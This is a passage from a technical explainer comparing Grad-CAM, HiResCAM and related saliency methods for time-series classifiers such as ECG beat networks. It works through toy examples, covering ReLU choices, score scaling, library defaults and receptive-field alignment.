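so positions 2 and 4 would have almost the same colour on a plot. Only position 4 counted. The value at position 2 could be anything from 0 to 4 and the class score would still be 8. HiResCAM gives (0, 0, 0, 8).

The HiResCAM map also needs careful reading here. It sums to the class score, but zeroing position 4 lowers the score only from 8 to 7.8, because position 2 then becomes the maximum. Bringing the score down to 0 requires zeroing both positions. The map cannot show that the two positions are substitutes, because it has only one number per position.

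The better map depends on the question. If a recording contains two nearly identical abnormal beats, HiResCAM may colour only one of them, and a little noise could switch the colour to the other. The colouring correctly shows which beat determined the score, but the Grad-CAM map or the feature maps themselves would be more useful for finding where else the abnormality occurs.

Real layers have many feature maps, each with its own maximum. With 128 feature maps, HiResCAM can colour up to 128 positions, so its attribution maps need not be as sparse as in this example.

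### Recurrent layers

A recurrent layer keeps a running summary, called its state, which it updates at each position. The class score often depends only on the final state. Sundaramoorthy and Karunanidhi use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), in which learned gates control how much of the old state to keep. The long short-term memory (LSTM) layer is an older design that also uses learned gates.

A simple recurrent layer shows the problem. At each position, the layer halves its state and then adds the value of the feature map. The class score is the final state. For the feature map (4, 0, 0, 1), the state goes from 4 to 2 to 1 to 1.5. The early 4 has shrunk to 0.5 by the end, so it contributes half as much to the score as the late 1.

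The gradient is (0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1), which averages to about 0.47. Grad-CAM therefore gives roughly (1.88, 0, 0, 0.47), so the first position looks four times as important as the last. HiResCAM gives (0.5, 0, 0, 1), which is right because this layer is linear.

GRUs and LSTMs are not linear, and their gradients can fade for other reasons. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) derives how this happens in an LSTM. The gradient for an early time step is the product of one factor per later step, and the forget gate largely determines the size of these factors. When they are below one, the product shrinks quickly.

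*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) measured the effect on three synthetic datasets, with the informative features placed early, in the middle or late. In an LSTM trained the ordinary way, the gradients located the features better the later they occurred. A modified training procedure removed this bias. The gradients were taken with respect to the input rather than feature maps, but HiResCAM on a recurrent head would probably have the same weakness. A low score for an early position could mean that the network had not retained information from it, or only that the gradient had become small.

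Averaging the gradient over time makes the attribution worse because it mixes early and late gradients into a single weight. *Interpreting video features* (2020) adapts Grad-CAM to video, including for networks with convolutional LSTM layers, and avoids this problem by averaging the gradient only within each frame, so each time step keeps its own weight. A one-dimensional series has no frame to average over, so the same formula becomes HiResCAM followed by a ReLU.

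In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues apply the method to captioning networks that combine convolutions with an LSTM, but this does not settle the matter for a recurrent ECG network of this kind. In the captioning networks, the LSTM runs over the words of the caption, while the map covers positions in the image. In the ECG network, the recurrent layer runs along the same axis as the map.

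### A network that cannot see part of its input

The worked examples show that Grad-CAM can highlight irrelevant positions, but not how often this happens in practice. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) studied image networks that could not use part of the picture, so any highlighting there had to be a mistake.

The first result is a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer with a ReLU, max pooling over small blocks, and a single linear layer, all without biases. The filter values and the linear layer's weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the image are then set to zero, so it cannot use that half.

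The theorem gives a lower bound on the average Grad-CAM score, after the ReLU, at any position. The proof makes no real use of the second dimension. For a series, with the latter half of the pooled positions cut off, the bound becomes

E[ReLU(M(t))] ≥ ((K − 20)/√K) × √(T′/(16π)) × (τ²/T) × ‖m(t)‖.

K is the number of filters and must be more than 20. T and T′ are the numbers of positions before and after the max pooling, and T′ must be even. ‖m(t)‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of the input values under the filter at position t. The average on the left is over random draws of the filters and weights.

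The right-hand side is positive wherever the input isn't zero, including the half that the head cannot use. Each map weight is an average of random numbers, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. The same is true of the signed map at any position, because it is a sum of feature-map values times these weights. The ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, which makes the average positive.

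This makes the theorem a little less striking than it first sounds. Before the ReLU, the average score is zero everywhere, and the same reasoning applies to the half that the network can use. The result is that an untrained network produces random colour wherever there is signal. (The 20 comes from a loose inequality in the proof. The exact average is positive for any number of filters.)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify studying an untrained network by citing work in which, in certain regimes, networks stay close to their starting weights during training. They also note that a single linear layer has been the dominant head since ResNet, but ResNet averages over positions before that layer. Such a head has no separate weights for the lower half, so this fault can't arise at the last convolutional layer.

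Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment on a trained network is more persuasive. They trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet with the first dense layer's weights permanently set to zero for the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps. Tracing this back through the convolutions, they found that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24%, could not affect the output. The network's first guess was still right on 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

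They then made two sets of 100 test pictures, each picture showing two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with one mostly in the blind area. They made one set by joining strips from two ImageNet photographs and the other with an image generator. For each map, they divided the norm of the scores in the blind area (the square root of the sum of their squares) by the norm of the whole map.

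| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

A uniformly bright map would score about 49%, the square root of 0.24, so Grad-CAM did favour the part of the picture that the network could use. A score of 22.7% of the norm is only about 5% of the sum of squares. The test was deliberately hard, with an animal placed where Grad-CAM was likely to highlight it by mistake. Still, a correct map would score zero, and the standard deviation of about 13 percentage points on the joined photographs means that some maps were much worse than the average.

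XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM did about as badly as Grad-CAM, even though Ablation-CAM uses no gradients. All three give a whole feature map one weight, and swapping Grad-CAM for another method of that type doesn't fix the problem.

HiResCAM's 0% follows from its definition, because the gradient is zero wherever the head's weights are zero. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the HiResCAM maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only 24% was invisible to the network. Each of the five usable rows of the feature maps depends on a large area of the picture, which extends well below where the enlarged map puts that row. HiResCAM was exact about positions in the last layer, but its blank areas on the picture included pixels that could affect the prediction.

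These are all image results. The algebra is the same for a series, but the percentages may differ, and there seems to be no published one-dimensional replication or reply. The experiment would be easy to repeat on ECGs. One could take a network with a flattened head, fix the head's weights at zero for the last quarter of the positions, train the network, and measure how much colour Grad-CAM puts on the part of the beat that can't affect the output.

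### Why the wrong map can look better

Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on ordinary photographs, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one fully connected layer. They measured the distance between each map and the true contributions of the positions. The distance was zero for HiResCAM, as expected from the proof. The average distance for Grad-CAM on the ResNet variant ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes.

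They also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, who did not know which method had made which map. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and better focused on the object. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 53% of answers and HiResCAM in 26%. Grad-CAM also outlined objects slightly better. On the ResNet variant, its average overlap was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM.

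So people who choose between the maps by eye may well prefer the less faithful one. A smooth patch of colour over the whole QRS complex can look more convincing than a few scattered positions, even if the head used only those positions.

HiResCAM can be more useful in practice as well as more exact. Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025), in *Through the Static*, turned malicious software into images and used maps from convolutional networks to mask the less important areas before training other classifiers. HiResCAM worked better than Grad-CAM for this. This result is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because a mask can help a second classifier without showing what the original network used.

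*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), by contrast, found a negligible difference between the two methods and attributed this to the small size (7 × 7) of MobileNetV2's last feature maps. The agreement probably comes instead from global average pooling, which MobileNetV2 normally ends in and which would make the two methods agree at any map size. In the examples above, the methods disagree completely even though the maps have only four positions.

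### Choosing a method from the architecture

The choice depends on what comes between the chosen layer and the class score, which one can read from the network's code.

| What follows the chosen layer | How the methods compare | What to use |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one linear layer | Identical and exact | Either |
| Global average pooling, then several layers | Identical but not exact | Either, with a check |
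| Flattening or weighted pooling, then one linear layer | Only HiResCAM is exact | HiResCAM |
| Global max pooling, then one linear layer | Only HiResCAM adds up to the class score (minus the bias) | HiResCAM for what set the score, Grad-CAM for where the pattern recurs |
| Flattening and several layers, a recurrent layer or more convolutions | They can differ, and neither is exact in general | HiResCAM, with a check |

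Several standard time-series classifiers belong in the first row at their last convolutional layer. They include the FCN, ResNet, Inception and the small network in *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (2024). HiResCAM is the safer default for code that has to handle different networks, because it is no worse than Grad-CAM when the head averages over time.

LayerCAM also keeps the gradient at each position, but it isn't a substitute because it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) points out that this discards negative contributions, so LayerCAM's scores don't add up to the class score even with a linear head.

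Maps from the other heads can be checked by zeroing each position in turn, as in the last section, and comparing the drops in the class score with the map. For a beat of 200 positions, this takes 200 passes through the head alone, which is usually fast. If the largest drops are not where the map is brightest, the map is misleading about that prediction. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) shows such a conflict for a silicon wafer with a defect in the centre. Covering parts of the picture showed that the model was sensitive to the centre, but Grad-CAM highlighted the lower left corner. This is a single example, and averaging the gradient may not have caused the conflict.

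Anyone still designing a network can also choose a head that is easier to explain. *Electrospray mode discrimination with current signal using deep convolutional neural network* replaced flattening with global average pooling in a one-dimensional network, on the grounds that flattening loses the location of the features. Flattening followed by a single linear layer does keep the location, because every number in the flattened list belongs to a known position, and HiResCAM can recover its contribution exactly. Global average pooling makes the map simpler but stops the head from using when a feature occurs. For heartbeats aligned on the QRS peak, that timing could be useful evidence, so it is worth comparing the accuracy of both heads before choosing one.

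## The ReLU, the class score and evidence against a class

As published, Grad-CAM ends with a ReLU that sets every negative score in the map to zero. In the four-position example, this changes the signed map (−0.25, 0.75, 2, −0.5) to the rectified map (0, 0.75, 2, 0). The two positions that counted against WPW now look like positions that contributed nothing to the class score. The rectified scores sum to 2.75, so they no longer add up to the class score minus the bias, which is 2.0.

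A ReLU can act on the feature maps, on the gradients or on the final map, and the effects are quite different.

### A ReLU on the feature maps

Taimeskhanov and colleagues define Grad-CAM with two separate ReLUs. The first is part of the network and rectifies the feature maps, and the second rectifies their weighted sum. Because the rectified maps contain no negative numbers, the sign of a map's weight shows whether the feature supports the class or counts against it wherever the filter detects it.

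If the code reads the layer before its ReLU, the signs no longer have this meaning. In the earlier example of this mistake, the pre-ReLU values were (−3, 2, 4, −1) and (1, 1, −2, 2), and the Grad-CAM scores summed to 0.125 instead of 2.0. At position 1, the ramp filter's −3 contributes −0.75, so most of the apparent evidence against WPW at that position comes from a value that the network discards. At position 3, the spike filter's −2 is multiplied by a negative weight and contributes +0.375, so the lack of a spike there counts as support for WPW.

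This mistake does not affect HiResCAM. Before the ReLU, the gradient for the ramp filter is 0.5 at positions 2 and 3 and zero at positions 1 and 4, where the ReLU outputs zero. Multiplying the gradient by the pre-ReLU value at each position gives (0, 1, 2, 0). The spike filter gives (−0.25, −0.25, 0, −0.5), and the two add up to the correct signed map, which sums to 2.0. This always works because a ReLU has a slope of 1 where it passes a value on and 0 where it outputs zero, so its slope times its input equals its output.

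Some networks have another layer after the last ReLU. The one-dimensional network in MathWorks' MATLAB example *Interpret Deep Learning Time-Series Classifications Using Grad-CAM* applies layer normalisation there, which subtracts an average and divides by the spread. A position where a filter detected nothing can then have a negative value, and a negative map weight turns that into a positive score. The sum test still passes if Grad-CAM is computed at the normalised layer, because only pooling and a linear layer follow it, but a score of zero no longer means that the filters detected nothing.

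### A ReLU on the gradients

Grad-CAM++, a popular variant, discards negative gradients before it computes the map weights:

αₖ = Σₜ aₖ(t) ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(t)).

aₖ(t) determines how much each position counts in the average. The method sets these values so that the feature maps, summed over positions and multiplied by their weights, reproduce the class score. *Grad CAM is equivalent to Grad CAM with positive gradients* argues that the method amounts to ordinary Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed.

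In the example, the spike filter has a gradient of −0.25 everywhere, so it contributes nothing to the map, which is 0.5 × A₁ = (0, 1, 2, 0), up to a constant. Position 4 is zero, as in the rectified map, but position 2 rises from 0.75 to 1 because the evidence against WPW there no longer offsets the evidence for it.

Keeping only positive gradients can even highlight a position that counts against the class. If the spike filter's value at position 2 were 6 instead of 1, the signed score there would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the position would count against WPW. Grad-CAM would leave it blank, but with only positive gradients its score would still be 1, half the height of the peak. For time series, this is a good reason to avoid Grad-CAM++ when measuring what a position contributed.

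GradCAMElementWise, a related method described in the pytorch-grad-cam library's *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, applies the ReLU to each product of gradient and feature map before adding up the products. When the feature maps have no negative values, a product is negative only if its gradient is negative, so the result is the same as LayerCAM's.

### A ReLU on the final map

Selvaraju and colleagues applied the final ReLU because they were interested only in features with a positive influence on the class, and they expected negative pixels to belong to other categories in the image. They report that without the ReLU, maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and did worse at localisation.

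This makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog. The region that counts against "cat" is probably the dog, which the map for "dog" would show. A localisation test also gives a higher score to a map that covers only one object.

A heartbeat is different, because "normal" and "WPW" are two descriptions of the same beat. The evidence against WPW may be a sharp, narrow upstroke exactly where a delta wave would be, and a cardiologist would want to see it. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, is similar. MathWorks' *Investigate ECG Signal Classifications Using Grad-CAM* lists the absence of P waves (the small bumps before each QRS complex) as one of the criteria clinicians use, so a clear P wave is evidence against atrial fibrillation. If the network has learned this, a rectified map for that class will colour the P wave the same as the flat line beside it.

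The other class's map doesn't reliably show the evidence that the ReLU removed. If the normal class has zero weights for both filters, its map is blank everywhere, even though the network still distinguishes the classes through the WPW weights.

Rectified maps can be identical for beats that the network classifies differently. If a second beat has the same A₁ but much stronger narrow spikes, so that A₂ is (6, 1, 0, 8), the signed map becomes (−1.5, 0.75, 2, −2) and the WPW score falls from 2.5 to −0.25. With the normal score at 0, the probability of WPW drops from 92% to 44%, and the network classifies the second beat as normal. The rectified map is still (0, 0.75, 2, 0).

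In a more extreme example, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals. They present this as robustness to tampering, which is fair if the aim is to find the dog. But it also shows that a map can look convincing for a class to which the network gives almost no probability, which makes the map less reassuring as an explanation of the network's answer.

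The ReLU can be useful when the only question is where a known pattern occurs, for instance when searching a long recording for candidate abnormal beats. Even then, saving the signed map keeps the negative values, which can't be recovered after the ReLU, and one can still apply the ReLU later.

### Counterfactual maps

Selvaraju and colleagues also propose a way to show evidence against a class. They negate the gradient before computing the map weights, then apply the ReLU as usual. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing the regions it highlights should make the network more confident in the class. They illustrate it with a picture of a cat and a dog.

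In the heartbeat example, the map weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map is (0.25, 0, 0, 0.5). The prediction about removal is exact with global average pooling and one linear layer, so zeroing both feature maps at position 4 raises the WPW score by 0.5, from 2.5 to 3.

The counterfactual map is the negative part of the signed map with its sign flipped. Subtracting it from the rectified map gives back the signed map, so the two maps together contain the same information unless they are rescaled separately. If software scales each one to a maximum of 1, they become (0, 0.375, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0, 1). Position 4 then seems to count against WPW as strongly as position 3 supports it, although it was only a quarter as strong before scaling.

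### Scaling for display

Most plotting code rescales the map before colouring it. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest score and divides by the range, so the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It turns the signed map into (0.1, 0.5, 1, 0).

A position that contributed nothing would now appear as 0.2, and position 1, which counted against WPW, appears as 0.1. On a blue-to-red scale, both would be similar shades of blue, so the reader couldn't tell that the first value was originally zero and the second was negative.

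The scaled value of zero also changes from beat to beat. The second beat has stronger spikes, and the same scaling gives about (0.13, 0.69, 1, 0), with zero at 0.5. Position 2 looks much more important than in the first beat, although its contribution is 0.75 in both.

This affects a comparison in *Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification*, which applies CAM with min-max scaling and no ReLU to recordings of rehabilitation exercises. A small network classifies each performance as good or bad. The paper compares two recordings classified as good, one correctly and one wrongly. An important moment has a stronger colour in the correctly classified recording, and the paper concludes that such moments get lower scores when the true class is not the predicted one. If the scaling used each recording's own minimum and maximum, as is usual, a higher peak or deeper trough elsewhere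 in one of the recordings could explain the entire difference in colour. Comparing the raw scores would show whether the moment scored differently before scaling.

The problem also affects rectified maps. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, has a scaling function that subtracts the map's minimum and then divides the result by its maximum. It turns a rectified map of (1, 1.2, 1.1, 1), where the support is spread almost evenly over time, into (0, 1, 0.5, 0).

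Dividing by the largest absolute score is better because it keeps zero at zero. The example becomes (−0.125, 0.375, 1, −0.25). A diverging colour scale, with a neutral colour at zero and contrasting colours on either side, then shows the sign of each score. A comparison of several beats should use the same divisor for all of them.

### Class score, probability or difference

Grad-CAM can explain any differentiable output, so the user has to choose which one to differentiate. Selvaraju and colleagues use the class score before softmax. This choice has a serious flaw when the network classifies by comparing scores.

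Suppose someone adds the same weight vₖ for feature map k to every class. Each class score then rises by

s = Σₖ vₖ mₖ,

where mₖ is the mean of feature map k. The amount s varies from beat to beat, but for any one beat it is the same for all classes. In softmax, adding s to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor, eˢ. No probability changes for any beat. The two networks are the same classifier.

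Their maps differ, because each class's map gains the term (1/T) Σₖ vₖ Aₖ(t). In the example, let the normal class have weights and a bias of zero, and add (0, 3) to the weights of both classes. The WPW weights go from (2, −1) to (2, 2), and the normal weights from (0, 0) to (0, 3). The WPW score rises from 2.5 to 5.5 and the normal score from 0 to 3, so the probability of WPW remains 92%. But the WPW map becomes

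(0.5, 1.5, 2, 1).

With a ReLU applied, the map was zero at position 4 before the change and is now half its peak value there. Narrow spikes, which previously counted against WPW, now seem to support it because they raise the WPW score, even though they raise the normal score by more.

Srinivas and Fleuret showed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that adding the same function to every class score can change the scores' gradients arbitrarily without changing the training error. Lerma and Lucas used this to attack Grad-CAM in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They altered an image classifier so that every class score depended strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. This radically changed the maps computed from class scores but did not change the probabilities or the maps computed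 from them.

Explaining the difference between two class scores, such as WPW minus normal, avoids this problem. The added term cancels, so the difference map is (−0.25, 0.75, 2, −0.5) both before and after the change. The map also shows why the network scored one class higher than the other, which is more useful to know.

This also matters for networks trained in the ordinary way, because the cross-entropy loss does not determine the part of the weights that all classes share. For each training beat, the gradient of the loss with respect to a class's weights is the vector of pooled means multiplied by p − 1 for the correct class and by p for every other class, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. These factors sum to zero across the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the classes' weights, which stays at its random initial value. Weight decay,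 a common penalty on large weights, pulls the sum toward zero.

In a two-class network with enough weight decay, the two classes' weights end up as negatives of each other. Each class's map is then close to half the difference map (or its negative), so the choice between them hardly matters. I expect ordinary networks to fall somewhere between that case and the example above, but a few lines of code are enough to check.

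Probabilities are immune to the added weights as well. If M_c is the signed map for the score of class c and p_c is its probability, the map for the probability is

p_c Σ_j p_j (M_c − M_j), summed over the other classes j.

This is a sum of difference maps, each weighted in proportion to the rival class's probability. With two classes there is only one rival, so the probability map is the difference map multiplied by p(1 − p). In the example the factor is 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.07.

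| Gradient taken of | Original weights | After adding (0, 3) to both classes |
|---|---|---|
| WPW class score | (−0.25, 0.75, 2, −0.5) | (0.5, 1.5, 2, 1) |
| WPW score minus normal score | (−0.25, 0.75, 2, −0.5) | (−0.25, 0.75, 2, −0.5) |
| WPW probability | (−0.018, 0.053, 0.14, −0.035) | (−0.018, 0.053, 0.14, −0.035) |

The drawback of using the probability is that the factor p(1 − p) can be very small. It is 0.25 for a beat on which the network is undecided and about 0.000045 for a beat with a score difference of 10. Raw scores are therefore smallest for the beats on which the network is most confident, and rounding can distort or erase them. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out a different drawback of using class scores. Two training runs can produce networks with the same outputs and the same gradients after softmax, but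 very different gradients before it.

With more than two classes, such as Ragonesi and colleagues' 24 heart regions, one can subtract either the runner-up's score or the average score of all the classes. Both cancel any weights the classes share, but the average doesn't depend on which class is chosen for comparison.

Some published networks output only probabilities. *SignalGrad-CAM*, by Pe, Buonocore and colleagues, presents a Python package for signals that tries to recover the class scores from them. A class score equals ln(p) plus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores. The package treats this second term as an unknown constant with no gradient, but the term changes with the feature maps and does have a gradient. The package therefore explains the log probability, not the class score. This is a legitimate choice, which Selvaraju and colleagues also make for image captions.

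The difference between two scores can still be recovered exactly, because the missing term is the same for both classes. The WPW score minus the normal score equals ln(p) for WPW minus ln(p) for normal, unless either probability has been rounded to zero.

### Blank maps from networks with one output

A two-class network often has a single output y, which a sigmoid function turns into the probability of the class coded as 1. The class coded as 0 gets the remaining probability and has no output of its own.

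Suppose WPW is coded as 1, and for one beat the ramp filter outputs only zeros while the spike filter outputs (0, 0, 4, 0). With the usual weights and bias, y is −0.5 and the probability of WPW is 38%, so the network classifies the beat as normal. The signed map is (0, 0, −1, 0). The ReLU makes it blank, although the spike filter's output at position 3 lowered the WPW score.

This will often happen for the class coded as 0. A beat gets that label when y is negative, and with a linear head the signed map sums to y minus the bias. Unless the bias is strongly negative, most of the map has to be negative too. Taking the gradient of −y instead gives (0, 0, 1, 0), the evidence for "normal". Maps that are colourful for one class and dark for the other may therefore reflect only how the labels were coded.

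Blank maps also have other causes. In *GradCam*, a PyTorch forum thread about an output of zero, a reply suggested that the gradients might be mostly negative, perhaps because the network's output was saturated, and recommended looking at the gradients and feature maps separately. Softmax saturation alone rarely produces an exact zero. At a probability of 0.999, for example, it shrinks the scores only about a thousandfold. The signed map would show whether a ReLU had set every value to zero.

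### Which class to explain when the network is wrong

For a misclassified series, Grad-CAM can explain either the class the network predicted or the correct class. In MathWorks' sensor example, where the network must detect artificial faults in synthetic signals, the maps for missed faults explain the correct class, "Sensor Failure". In MathWorks' ECG example, the maps for missed cases of atrial fibrillation explain whichever label the network gave instead.

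So colour in the sensor example marks evidence that the network found but that was insufficient, while colour in the ECG example marks evidence for the wrong answer. A reader who confuses the two will draw the opposite conclusion. Selvaraju and colleagues plot both classes when they analyse errors. The difference map shows both classes together, with evidence for the mistake on one side of zero and evidence against it on the other.

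### What common software does by default

Captum, a library for PyTorch, returns the signed map unless the user sets `relu_attributions=True`. It averages the gradient over however many axes the layer has, so it works on one-dimensional networks without changes. The user picks the layer and the class, and Captum takes the gradient of whatever the network returns.

Anyone who copies the example in its documentation may get a map they didn't intend. The network in the example returns class probabilities, so the map is computed for a probability rather than a class score. The chosen layer is the convolution itself, so if the ReLU is a separate layer, as it often is, the map uses activations from before the ReLU.

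pytorch-grad-cam explains the highest-scoring class by default. On a network with one output, that is always the class coded as 1. A copy of an older version of its code on Hugging Face sets negative scores to zero and then rescales the map, with no option to turn off either step. It also expects feature maps with two spatial axes, so a time series would need a dummy axis. Users can define their own targets, including combinations of classes, which makes a difference map possible, but the ReLU still removes the negative half.

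MATLAB's *gradCAM* function takes the gradient of the network's final layer. In MathWorks' one-dimensional examples with a listed architecture, that layer is the softmax, so the maps are attributions for probabilities. For the two-class sensor network, the map has the same shape as the difference map, which is desirable. The reference page recommends taking the feature maps from the last ReLU layer for most tasks, but the default is the last layer that still has a time axis, which in these networks is the layer normalisation. The page doesn't mention a ReLU on the final map, so the output may contain negative numbers and is worth checking.

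| | Captum | pytorch-grad-cam (older copy) | MATLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative scores | Kept | Set to zero | Not specified |
| Rescaling | None | Each map to between 0 and 1 | Left to the user |
| Gradient taken of | The output the user selects | The highest output | The final layer, often softmax |
| Feature maps | Output of the layer the user names | Output of the layer the user names | Last layer with a time axis |

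Two studies that both report "Grad-CAM with default settings" could therefore differ in the sign, the scale, the output and the layer.

### What to publish

In most cases the best map to publish is the signed map of a score difference, computed from the feature maps after their ReLU. In Captum it takes a few lines:

```
def margin(x):
    y = net(x)                      # class scores, before softmax
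    return y[:, WPW] - y[:, NORMAL]

gc = LayerGradCam(margin, net.pool)
M  = gc.attribute(x, attribute_to_layer_input=True)
```

If the pooling layer comes directly after the right ReLU, you can name the pooling layer and ask for its input instead of finding the ReLU. For a network with one output, `margin` should return y for evidence for the class coded as 1, and −y for evidence for the other class.

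The methods section should name the layer, the output that was differentiated, and any ReLU or rescaling. The figure needs a colour bar labelled with actual values and a neutral colour at zero, with the same limits for every series that readers might compare. Printing the class scores and the bias beside each map also helps readers run the sum test and see how much of the class score the map accounts for. If a journal or collaborator wants the rectified version for comparison with older work, it can go next to the signed map, with the raw signed scores in the supplementary data.

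## From positions in the last layer to time steps in the input

Grad-CAM scores each position in a layer's output, but the plot shows those scores as colours on the heartbeat. Drawing them along the time axis requires first working out which time steps can affect each position. Most software skips this step and simply stretches the map to the length of the series, which can put a score in the wrong place.

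### How much of the series a position covers

In the first layer, a position depends on as many time steps as the filter is long. A filter in the second layer covers several neighbouring first-layer positions, so it reaches further. How much further depends on the first layer's stride, the number of time steps its filter moves at a time. For L layers with filter lengths k₁ to k_L and strides s₁ to s_L, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives

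r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

S = s₁s₂…s_L

Here r is the size of the receptive field and S is the spacing, the number of time steps between neighbouring positions. Pooling layers affect r and S in the same way as convolutions. A ReLU acts on one value at a time, so it changes neither.

The location also depends on padding. If layer l adds pₗ zeros at the start of its input, the total shift is P = Σₗ pₗ × s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁. Counting from 0, position n covers the time steps from Sn − P to Sn − P + r − 1, and the centre of that stretch is

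c(n) = Sn − P + (r − 1)/2.

| Network | Receptive field | Spacing | Position n covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters of length 8, 5 and 3, stride 1 | 1 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 14 | 1 | n − 6 to n + 7 |
| Two causal filters of length 3, stride 1 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 1 | n − 4 to n |
| Four filters of length 5, stride 2 | 1 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 61 | 16 | 16n − 30 to 16n + 30 |

The top row is for Wang and colleagues' FCN, assuming the software puts the extra padding zero for the filter of length 8 on the right. A causal filter has all its padding on the left, so it uses only the current time step and earlier ones. The bottom row assumes two zeros of padding at each end of every layer.

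Fourteen time steps may cover very little of a signal. Ragonesi and colleagues' ECGs have one time step per millisecond, and a normal QRS complex lasts roughly 80 to 100 ms. They tuned the filter lengths for their own networks, but with the FCN's original lengths, no position in the last layer would cover a whole QRS complex, and the network would have to classify the beat from an average over short pieces of it. Wang and colleagues' ResNet stacks three blocks of the same convolutions, so each position covers 1 + 3 × 13 = 40 time steps.

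A map with one score per time step can still be imprecise. PhaseNet, the seismic network in *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection*, shortens its input in four steps, with filters of length 7 and a stride of 4, and then lengthens it again. Its output has a value for each of 3,001 samples, but each value can depend on at least 1 + 6 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 511 of them, or about five seconds at 100 samples per second.

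The formula gives the longest stretch of input that can affect the output, but time steps near the middle usually have more influence. With two stacked layers of length-3 filters, the middle of the five time steps reaches the output through three routes, its neighbours through two, and the outermost steps through one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove that the distribution of influence approaches a bell curve as layers are added. They call the part of the input with real influence the effective receptive field. Its share of the theoretical receptive field shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of layers, though the effective field grows during training.

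Papers sometimes confuse the effective receptive field with the theoretical one. *Interpretable AI for Time-Series* (2025) reports an "effective" receptive field of about 200 time steps for the last layer of its ResNet, but calculates it with the formula for the theoretical receptive field. The paper is still more informative than most, which don't report a receptive field size.

The inputs that influence a position are not always centred on it, either. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested the assumption that a position depends only on the part of an image directly beneath it. They altered the image in small steps until the features at one position approached zero, then looked at which pixels had changed. In a 101-layer ResNet, some positions depended on a small area, such as a bear's ear, and others on much of the body and background. In the deeper of their face-recognition networks,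 positions along the top edge of the feature map depended on the centre of the face. This evidence comes from a handful of pictures, and most time-series networks are far shallower, but it is a reason to measure influence in a deep time-series network.

### Stretching the map

If the chosen layer has fewer positions than the series has time steps, Wang and colleagues advise upsampling the map to the length of the series. Nearest-neighbour interpolation repeats each score, which produces visible blocks. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between neighbouring scores. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* does this to reach 400 time steps, and notes that the localisation is coarse.

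Suppose two neighbouring positions, 16 time steps apart, have scores of 0.75 and 2. Linear interpolation adds 15 values between them, so the plot shows support for the class rising steadily, even though the network computed no scores at those intermediate time steps. This could be misleading on a WPW beat, where a reader is looking for a gradual onset.

Interpolation can also change the scores the network did compute. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Question for torch.nn.functional.interpolate*, a user doubled the length of an eight-value series and found that its peak had fallen from 0.85 to 0.81. By default, the new points lie a quarter of the old spacing to either side of the old ones, so none lands on the peak. Bicubic interpolation, which MathWorks offers for Grad-CAM maps, can overshoot. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.interpolate*, it can produce negative values in an image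 that had none, so a rectified map could falsely appear to contain evidence against the class.

Misplaced scores are harder to notice. PyTorch's `align_corners` setting determines how the old and new points line up. When it is off, the default, PyTorch treats each value as a small interval and matches the outer edges of the two series. When it is on, PyTorch matches the centres of the first and last values. Neither option takes the receptive field into account. For a beat of 200 time steps, the stride-2 network has 13 positions with padding and 9 without, and linear stretching puts them here:

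| | First position | Middle position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With padding:** true centre | 0 | 96 | 192 |
| `align_corners=False` | 7.2 | 99.5 | 191.8 |
| `align_corners=True` | 0 | 99.5 | 199 |
| **Without padding:** true centre | 30 | 94 | 158 |
| `align_corners=False` | 10.6 | 99.5 | 188.4 |
| `align_corners=True` | 0 | 99.5 | 199 |

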